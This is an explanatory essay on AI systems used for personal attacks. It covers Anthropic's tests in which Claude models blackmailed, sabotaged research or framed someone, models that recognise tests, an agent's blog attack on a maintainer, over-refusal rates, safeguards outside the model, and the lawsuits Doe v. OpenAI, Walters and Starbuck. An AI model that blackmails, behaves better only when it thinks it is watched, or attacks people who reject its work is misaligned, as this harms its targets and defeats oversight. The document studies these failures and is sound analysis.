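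Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They believe it fell back, in the unfamiliar role of an agent, on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In a related scenario about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to that name.

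They then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
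| The same method with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action had little effect by itself, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action accounted for most of the improvement. The advice training in the last row is the most striking result, because it used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above and looked nothing like the test. In its examples, a person is tempted to break a rule for a reasonable end, and the model discusses it with them. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

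Another experiment trained a different starting model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail, measured on its own, fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents survived later training that rewarded good responses.

How far the improvement extended beyond the test depended on the training method. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score but did not improve the model's behaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audits. A developer who relied on this method would lose the test as a warning while most of the problem remained. The model with the advice training did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour.

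None of the three scenarios involves a stranger who rejects an agent's work, so the benefit for a case like Shambaugh's is uncertain. General restraint should help there too, but MJ Rathbun's persona file included an instruction not to stand down, and training that works under neutral instructions may fail under combative ones. Researchers could test this by having a simulated maintainer reject an agent's code many times, with and without such a file, and counting the personal attacks.

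### Perfect scores and models that recognise tests

According to Anthropic's summary in *Teaching Claude why*, as quoted by skybrian, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone.

The earliest of those scores are weak evidence. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Both models also often said they seemed to be in a test. Anthropic declined for this reason to give full results in Haiku 4.5's system card, the safety report it published with the model, and said it did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

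Later models were not trained on near-copies of the test, which makes their scores more informative. But the blackmail story was widely reported, and newer models' training data probably includes accounts of it. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older models partly to avoid this problem.

Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as well as in the model's words. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of audit transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching,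 or take a harmful step because it assumes that the victim is fictional.

The previous version, Mythos 5.1, was relatively prone to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model's system card. Someone who wants a dossier on Marta could therefore claim to be investigating her for the pharmacy. In the system card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests that have little to do with personal attacks.

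### Why a model cannot easily tell an attack from criticism

Suppose two people ask a model for help with identical posts about Marta. The post points out that she refused the baker for missing a deadline but once filed a form late herself, and it says the committee should explain its rules. One person is a resident who wants stalls allotted fairly. The other is a friend of the baker who has posted something similar every day for a fortnight to wear Marta down. The model isn't given those earlier posts.

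Blackmail, the behaviour that Anthropic tested most prominently, is one of the easiest attacks for a model to identify as wrong because the demand and the threat usually both appear in the message. Defamation is harder to identify because it requires knowing that a claim is false, and models rarely have much information about private people. Harassment can also be hard to identify because the repetition that defines it may not appear in a single request. A model that never blackmails might still write a damaging post and classify it as fair comment.

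Dividing the work into ordinary-looking steps also hides its purpose. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because agents routinely break long tasks into small ones. Checking the finished post would catch more than checking each step, but it would still miss the sender's history with Marta.

A model can comply with part of a request. It could help the resident criticise what Marta did as chair, include the reason she gave, leave out her drink-driving conviction and decline to guess at her motives. Under those rules, the post about Shambaugh would have left out the claim that he was insecure and included his explanation that the task was for beginners. It could still have contained the misleading comparison of 36% with 25%.

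### The cost of refusing too much

People with a legitimate reason to write down damaging facts about someone, such as victims reporting to the police, usually far outnumber attackers, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many of them. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests about named people, 100 of which are for attacks. If it refuses 90% of the attacks and 5% of the other requests, it refuses 90 requests for attacks and 495 legitimate ones.

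Mistaken refusals rose sharply as the Apertus models were fine-tuned. Xu and colleagues measured them with a set of difficult requests, most of them harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of the requests after its first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% at the end, while the larger model's share rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so the increase is more meaningful than the final figures. The finished small model still complied with nearly a third of the jailbreaks, so it refused too few harmful requests as well as too many harmless ones.

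A mistaken refusal can also cause harm indirectly, as when one sent the Ars Technica reporter to ChatGPT and its false quotations.

### What refusal cannot cover

Refusal protects a target only if the attacker has no other model to use. The Chinese operators went ahead with their campaign within two weeks of ChatGPT's refusal. Attackers can also run open models privately, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that further training after release can remove these models' refusals altogether.

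The Apertus team also tested versions of its models that don't refuse requests, to see whether they could help someone build a weapon or run a disinformation campaign. The team considers the models' limited abilities a more important defence against malicious use than their refusals.

That defence is much weaker against personal attacks. Building a chemical weapon takes rare knowledge, but writing a cruel letter takes only a few facts and fluent prose, which small models can produce. In several less widely used languages, however, the team could not get the models to write text that evaded free AI detectors. A platform might use such a detector, but someone who has just received a threat is unlikely to.

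### Approval before publication and other outside safeguards

Other safeguards operate outside the model and limit what an agent may do with the model's text. They fail in different places, so some can work where others fail.

| Safeguard | If a person orders the attack | If an agent starts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Can stop a plain request | May find no harmful request to refuse | Users can remove it from open models |
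| Approval before publication | Does not help, because the operator approves | Stops it if the operator reads the draft | Inattentive operators |
| Narrow permissions | Does not help, because the operator can widen them | Stops it if the agent has no means of publishing | A less useful agent |
| Monitoring by the model's company | Can lead to a ban | Can alert the company | Covers only the company's own models |
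| Moderation by the website | Can remove the text | Can remove the text | Usually comes after publication |

One of Shambaugh's readers had suggested approval before publication. This would have taken Rathbun's operator little time, since reading the post about Shambaugh at 240 words a minute takes less than five minutes.

The rule has to be part of the software that holds the agent's passwords. An instruction in the persona file to ask first would be much weaker, because the model may not follow it and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the file. A hold in the publishing software stops the text from going out until a person releases it, whatever the model does.

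The greater difficulty is getting people to read what they approve. An operator who checks 60 drafts a day, at a minute each, spends an hour on them and will soon start approving them unread. Rathbun's operator was already leaving most replies to the agent. The operator would have far fewer drafts to check if the system held for approval only those that name someone or go to a public blog instead of a code review. The approval screen could also show the person's name and each accusation separately, so that they are hard to miss.

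Narrow permissions require less attention. An agent that fixes code needs to submit changes and answer questions about them, but it doesn't need a website of its own. Without one, Rathbun could still have insulted Shambaugh in a GitHub comment. But maintainers could have hidden the comment, and readers would have seen Shambaugh's explanation on the same page.

Even when the operator wants the attack, their approval still serves one purpose if the website keeps the record, because they can no longer claim that the agent published the text without their knowledge. A record on the operator's own machine would be much less reliable, because the operator could alter it.

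## Doe v. OpenAI and legal responsibility for machine-written attacks

A California court may have to decide what an AI company owes someone attacked by one of its users after the company's safeguards have failed. On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write dozens of psychological reports about her, then sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

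These are one side's allegations. Doe did not have the man's chat logs when she sued, so she inferred what happened in his conversations from the reports, his own descriptions and emails he sent to OpenAI and copied to her. This is good evidence of what the reports contained, but weaker evidence of whether the model shaped his view of her or only put it into writing.

### How the clinical form lends authority

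According to Doe, the man became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, and GPT-4o encouraged him. When she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". He also had the model analyse their break-up, and it turned his accusations into documents that looked like professional assessments of her.

One report rated Doe on twelve behavioural dimensions and gave her a final score of 26%. Another gave her 26% for integrity and him 96%. Doe also told OpenAI about a score of 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26%, so it was probably the twelve-dimension rating with ten points per dimension. Some reports named a citation style that sounded like the American Psychological Association's, but Doe alleges that no such style exists. The model also described its analysis as $3,000-an-hour-level work.

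People discount an insult from a former partner because they can see who is speaking and why. A score obscures the speaker by making it seem that a neutral examiner measured Doe on a scale that applies to everyone, and the decimal point makes the measurement look precise. A psychologist would normally examine the person and use tests already tried on many other people, which is what makes a low score meaningful. Doe alleges that the model had only her former boyfriend's account to go on, and if so, the 26% was not a measurement of her at all.

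If the baker tells Marta's employer that she is dishonest, the employer will probably wonder what he has against her, but a twelve-page "integrity assessment" from him may make the employer wonder what she did to score so badly.

The reports may also have convinced the man who ordered them. He sent OpenAI a link to one and called it "AI scientific research". Unlike someone who forges a psychologist's letter, a person who asks a chatbot for an assessment can believe the result. Doe told OpenAI that the reports validated his beliefs and made his stalking more extreme.

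### The alleged warnings to OpenAI

Doe alleges that OpenAI had several chances to stop him.

| Date | What Doe alleges |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closed the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal |
| 29 August | OpenAI restored the account and apologised to him |
| About 31 August | He emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that named Doe, and the team treated his messages as a login problem |
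| 13 November | Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban |
| 14 November | OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more |
| November to January | He left her threatening messages |
| January 2026 | Police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon |

Doe's own report in November is the most important of these warnings, because it named the user and the victim and described the misuse. OpenAI's policies at the time prohibited harassment, defamation and scoring people by their personal traits.

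The August warning is less clear. Doe alleges that the employee who restored the account could see a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But her evidence for that title is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, nearly four weeks later, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee looked. The screenshot also shows the title "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that this title more likely refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses than to a plan to kill. The complaint lists several of his documents on the theory, which supports that reading.

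Doe also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats, but in the one incident she describes in detail, he had it convert a threatening message into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and sent the result to her and her family. Free converters do the same job, so the model added little to the threat. However, because he used ChatGPT, OpenAI could have detected the threat.

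### Doe's claims and OpenAI's response

Doe brings six claims. None is for defamation, although she calls the reports defamatory.

Doe's most distinctive claim is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone hands a dangerous thing to a person they should know will misuse it, such as a car to a drunk friend. She argues that OpenAI did this when it restored the man's account, and again when it left the account open after her report. She also claims general negligence and negligent failure to warn. Two product liability claims allege that GPT-4o was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. She also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including the unlicensed practice of psychology.

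In her design claim, Doe alleges that OpenAI told its models in 2022 to refuse harassment and reject false premises, and that by May 2024 it had replaced those rules with instructions to stay in the conversation. To win on this claim, she would have to show that the man would have acted differently if the model had followed the older rules. The entrustment claim looks easier to prove because it depends mainly on what OpenAI knew about him and when, which emails can show.

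Besides damages, Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing clinical or diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would have prevented the reports about her. It might also stop ChatGPT from answering a frightened person who asks whether a partner's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse. A ban on scoring named people in the style of a professional assessment would interfere less with such requests.

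Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the accounts that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of her report almost five months earlier.

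OpenAI's arguments in another case suggest how it may defend itself. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If Doe's November email is genuine, OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in her case, but it can still deny that it had a duty. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens. Doe would need the court to extend that kind of duty to a company that sells access to a chatbot.

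On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. The order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. It is unclear whether he extended the suspension in May. The logs may matter more than the suspension, because they would show what the model contributed.

*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) had asked for a broader order that would also require OpenAI to make sure the man had not opened new accounts. Volokh objects that even the narrower order cut off the man's access to a source of information, though he was not a party to the case and could not argue against it. OpenAI raised a similar point, citing a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on sex offenders using social media. OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, but a court that forces it to do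 so restricts someone's speech. Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justifiable for a person whom a court has found to be seriously ill and to have committed a crime.

Doe's position also differs from that of most people suing OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases, coordinated by a San Francisco court, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT harmed its users, either themselves or their relatives. Doe instead accuses a man who used ChatGPT of targeting her. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, but OpenAI can argue that the man's deliberate choices caused the harm, rather than its product.

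### Defamation when no person wrote the text

According to Doe, a man chose the target, ordered the reports and sent them out. If an agent chooses the target, writes the reports and sends them without being told to, the victim may struggle to show that any person defamed them.

A plaintiff in a US defamation case generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault, and caused them harm. Courts developed these requirements for human authors, and each is harder to apply when the author is an AI agent.

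#### False statement of fact

Machine authorship doesn't make a statement any less false, but it lets a defendant argue that nobody would take the statement as fact. That argument helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge noted that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the claim was untrue. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had not been harmed.

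A Munich court took a stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check its answers. The judges disagreed, partly because the sources cited in the summaries did not support the claims, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The court treated the summaries as Google's own new statements and, according to Security Management, denied them free speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. Google plans to appeal.

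An agent's blog post is closer to the Munich case than to the Georgia one, because it usually carries no warning about errors and many readers will not know that software wrote it.

#### Publication

In defamation law, a defendant publishes a statement by deliberately or carelessly causing it to reach at least one person besides its target. Someone who gives an agent a website and tells it to write frequent blog posts arguably meets this test, even for a post they never saw.

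The legal position is less clear when only software reads the accusation. If Marta loses out on a job because a hiring system marked her down for a post the employer never saw, nobody received the statement in the traditional sense.

#### Fault

A private person usually has to show that the defendant was negligent, meaning careless about the truth. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Both tests apply to a person, and an AI agent is not legally a person.

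Negligence law applies fairly well to machine-written attacks, because a court can ask what precautions a reasonable operator would have taken. The actual malice standard fits them poorly because it depends on what the defendant believed, and an operator who never reads the agent's posts has no beliefs about whether they are true. Inattention could therefore become a defence. The Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, but a plaintiff would have to show that the operator suspected a problem and chose not to look.

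The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, alleging that its chatbot falsely accused him of serious crimes and told him Google had deliberately biased it against him. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) calls the second allegation a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She thought it was too early to rule out that a chatbot could examine its own programming. Judges at this stage generally assume that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not endorse the theory. The theory is weak because a model can produce a plausible confession for a user who already suspects bias.

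Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta. He settled it in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement left the legal questions open.

A complaint to the company is better evidence of fault than a chatbot's confession. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence and kept making false claims about him long after he told the company they were wrong. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026 and that he filed an amended complaint on 14 October. If he proves his account, Google cannot say that it had no reason to doubt the output. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who leaves an agent's post online after its target objects.

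#### Harm

Plaintiffs can rarely trace a loss to a particular text, but Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has unusually good evidence. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The state had never sued it. The company sued Google in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court that summer, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). The case's progress since then is unclear.

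Most individuals could not produce such witnesses. An employer who rejects Marta has no reason to tell her what a search turned up. The law presumes harm from some accusations, such as serious crime or unfitness for one's profession, but the plaintiff must still prove fault.

### Was the matplotlib post defamatory?

Shambaugh calls the agent's post about him defamatory. A court might well disagree, because its checkable claims are mostly true and its most hurtful parts are mostly opinion.

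| Part of the post | Can anyone check it? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| His accepted speed improvements | Yes | True, so not defamatory |
| The agent's 36% improvement | Yes | Matches his own benchmark and says nothing false about him |
| The claim that he rejected the code because an agent wrote it | Yes | Close to the reason he gave, but omits that the task was for beginners |
| Hypocrisy, prejudice and gatekeeping | No | Opinion, unless it implies false facts |
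| Insecurity | No | Probably opinion, since it is a guess about his feelings |
| An anxious thought in quotation marks | Yes | False if readers think he said it |

The omission is Shambaugh's best argument. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can imply a false fact when the facts given to support it are incomplete. Readers who did not know that the task was for beginners could conclude that he had applied a double standard. However, his explanation was on the page where the agent posted its link.

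The invented thought could also support a claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a made-up quotation can be defamatory. But the agent introduced the passage as what it thought had happened, so many people would understand that his thoughts were imagined.

If Shambaugh could show that something in the post was false, the agent's log would help him prove carelessness, because it records his stated reason, which the post then left out. The same omission by a human author would suggest indifference to the truth. Courts have no settled rule for deciding whether to treat an operator who never opened an agent's files as knowing what was in them.

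The reports about Doe would probably make a stronger defamation case against the man who distributed them. According to her complaint, one report said she had lied on a particular occasion, which a court could investigate. The scores also imply that somebody carried out a real assessment. OpenAI could answer that its model showed the reports only to the man who supplied the accusations, and that he then chose to spread them. That may be one reason Doe's lawyers relied on negligence and product liability rather than defamation.

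### Who could be liable for an agent's attack

The victim of an attack like the one on Shambaugh could consider suing four parties.

| Possible defendant | Best argument against them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gave the agent a blog and left it unsupervised | Anonymity |
| Model company | Its model produced the words | Showing which model, and that the company was at fault |
| Maker of the agent software | Its defaults made unsupervised posting easy | The operator chose the settings and accounts |
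| Hosting platform | Kept the post online after a complaint | Section 230 |

The operator is the most natural defendant, because they chose the accounts, the instructions and the level of supervision. The agent disputed this in a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, arguing that a boss can dismiss a badly behaved subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator can switch an agent off, delete its memory or take away its blog, which is more control than any employer has over a worker.

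California has made it harder for operators to blame their agents. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include an OpenClaw agent.

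AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself, but they may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). If Rathbun's operator faced a California court, they could still argue that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer, using many of the facts that would have supported the barred defence. The combative persona file and the habit of leaving replies to the agent would count against them. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the post was defamatory, because AB 316 does not create a new claim.

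A model company is less directly involved in the attack than the operator. Shambaugh could not easily tell which company to sue because the operator had switched between several companies' models. None of those companies had received a warning like the one Doe says she sent.

A plaintiff could argue that publishing without approval is an unsafe default. The maker of OpenClaw could answer that the operator provided the accounts and the instruction to blog. But courts have little experience applying product liability to software that volunteers give away and users rewrite.

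Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect GitHub, which hosted the agent's account but did not write its posts. The protection can be broad. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge relied on it to dismiss claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

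Model companies have a weaker claim to Section 230's protection because their own systems generate the text. The law does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that AI-generated material could fall outside its protection, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Elon Musk's AI company lost a procedural bid to pause or move a case brought by women over sexual deepfakes that they say Grok generated.

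### Harassment and data protection law

Defamation law does not help people whom an attacker torments with true facts, but harassment law can, because it generally concerns a pattern of conduct and its effect on the victim. Doe obtained an emergency protective order, and her lawyers say police also had a warrant to arrest the man for electronic harassment and stalking.

Harassment law is also hard to apply to agents. Criminal harassment generally requires a pattern of conduct, and a single blog post is usually not one. It also generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against an operator who didn't order the attack. A protective order is more practical, since a court can tell an operator to stop the agent from contacting someone and punish the operator if the contact continues.

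European data protection law applies earlier, when someone collects the information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person who compiles a dossier needs a lawful basis, must keep it accurate and normally has to tell its subject. The subject can ask for corrections and, in some circumstances, deletion. These rules can cover true and public facts, so they protect practical obscurity better than defamation law does. The regulation has exceptions for journalism and purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that putting someone's details on an open website is not purely personal. The rules are of little use against an operator who can't be found.

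### Proposals to identify agents and trace operators

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable, let victims trace an agent to its owner and require platforms to enforce these rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against writing new law for each new technology. He says lawmakers cannot predict how technology will develop and large companies tend to shape the rules to their own advantage. He thinks general principles, such as the duty to compensate people for harm, can already deal with AI.

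The recent cases partly support Dickinson. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents in Starbuck's case, and most of Doe's claims are much older than chatbots. But general principles help only if the victim can identify the defendant, and Rathbun's operator, unlike OpenAI and Google, is anonymous. Tracing is therefore the part of Shambaugh's proposal that would add most to existing law.

Labelling agents would achieve less, because a label would show that software wrote a post but not who ran the software. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, and this did not help him find its operator. Malicious operators would also leave the label off, and platforms cannot reliably catch them. Li's timing method, for example, left nearly a third of Moltbook accounts unclassified. Labels would still help targets who might otherwise fear that an obsessive human was pursuing them.

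A tracing system could work like car number plates. The public would see only an identifier, and the platform would hold the owner's name and release it under a court order. But a platform that demands names only from agents has to know which accounts are agents, and if it cannot tell, it may end up demanding identification from everyone. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech, and some people depend on it for their safety. Chinese security officials have already discussed forging American court papers to get posts removed, and a store of dissidents' names would give them a stronger reason to try.

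Victims in the United States already have a more limited option. They can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account records. Many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit, which protects critics from companies that only want to unmask them. This requirement could also have stopped Shambaugh, because a claim about a post that is mostly opinion may not meet it.

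Shambaugh's search for the operator suggests a compromise. He asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and post it on one of the agent's accounts, to prove they controlled the agent without revealing their name. Platforms could use a similar check to give every agent a reachable contact. Although this would not give a target anyone to sue, the target could ask for a correction, and an operator who ignored the request would find it harder to deny fault later.

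Strict liability would make operators pay for harm their agents cause even if the operators were careful, as owners of dangerous animals often must. It would encourage supervision, but it conflicts with *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. A legislature could instead define what counts as carelessness, for example by requiring a person to approve any post that accuses someone by name. This would make negligence easier to prove while keeping the fault requirement.

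New kinds of company could weaken operator liability. Claims Journal mentions a Delaware plan to give legal personhood to firms that AI runs autonomously. Victims could then sue such a firm, but it might have no money, while its founders' own assets stayed out of reach. Compulsory insurance would reduce that risk.

Requiring platforms to remove a post whenever someone complains would help people like Marta, but it would also help harassers silence their targets. The operators in the Chinese campaign had already filed thousands of complaints against a critic on X. A safer rule would require platforms to review complaints promptly, tell both sides the result and allow an appeal. Doe alleges that OpenAI sent her a sympathetic reply but nothing further, so even a duty to report back might have helped her.

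None of these rules would reach an operator who runs an open model on a private machine and posts through a foreign website. They would work better against careless operators who use ordinary accounts, as Rathbun's operator did. In those cases, the least intrusive measure would be to preserve login and payment records once someone files a credible complaint, and to release them only if a court agrees. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, but the records most likely to identify its operator are private.
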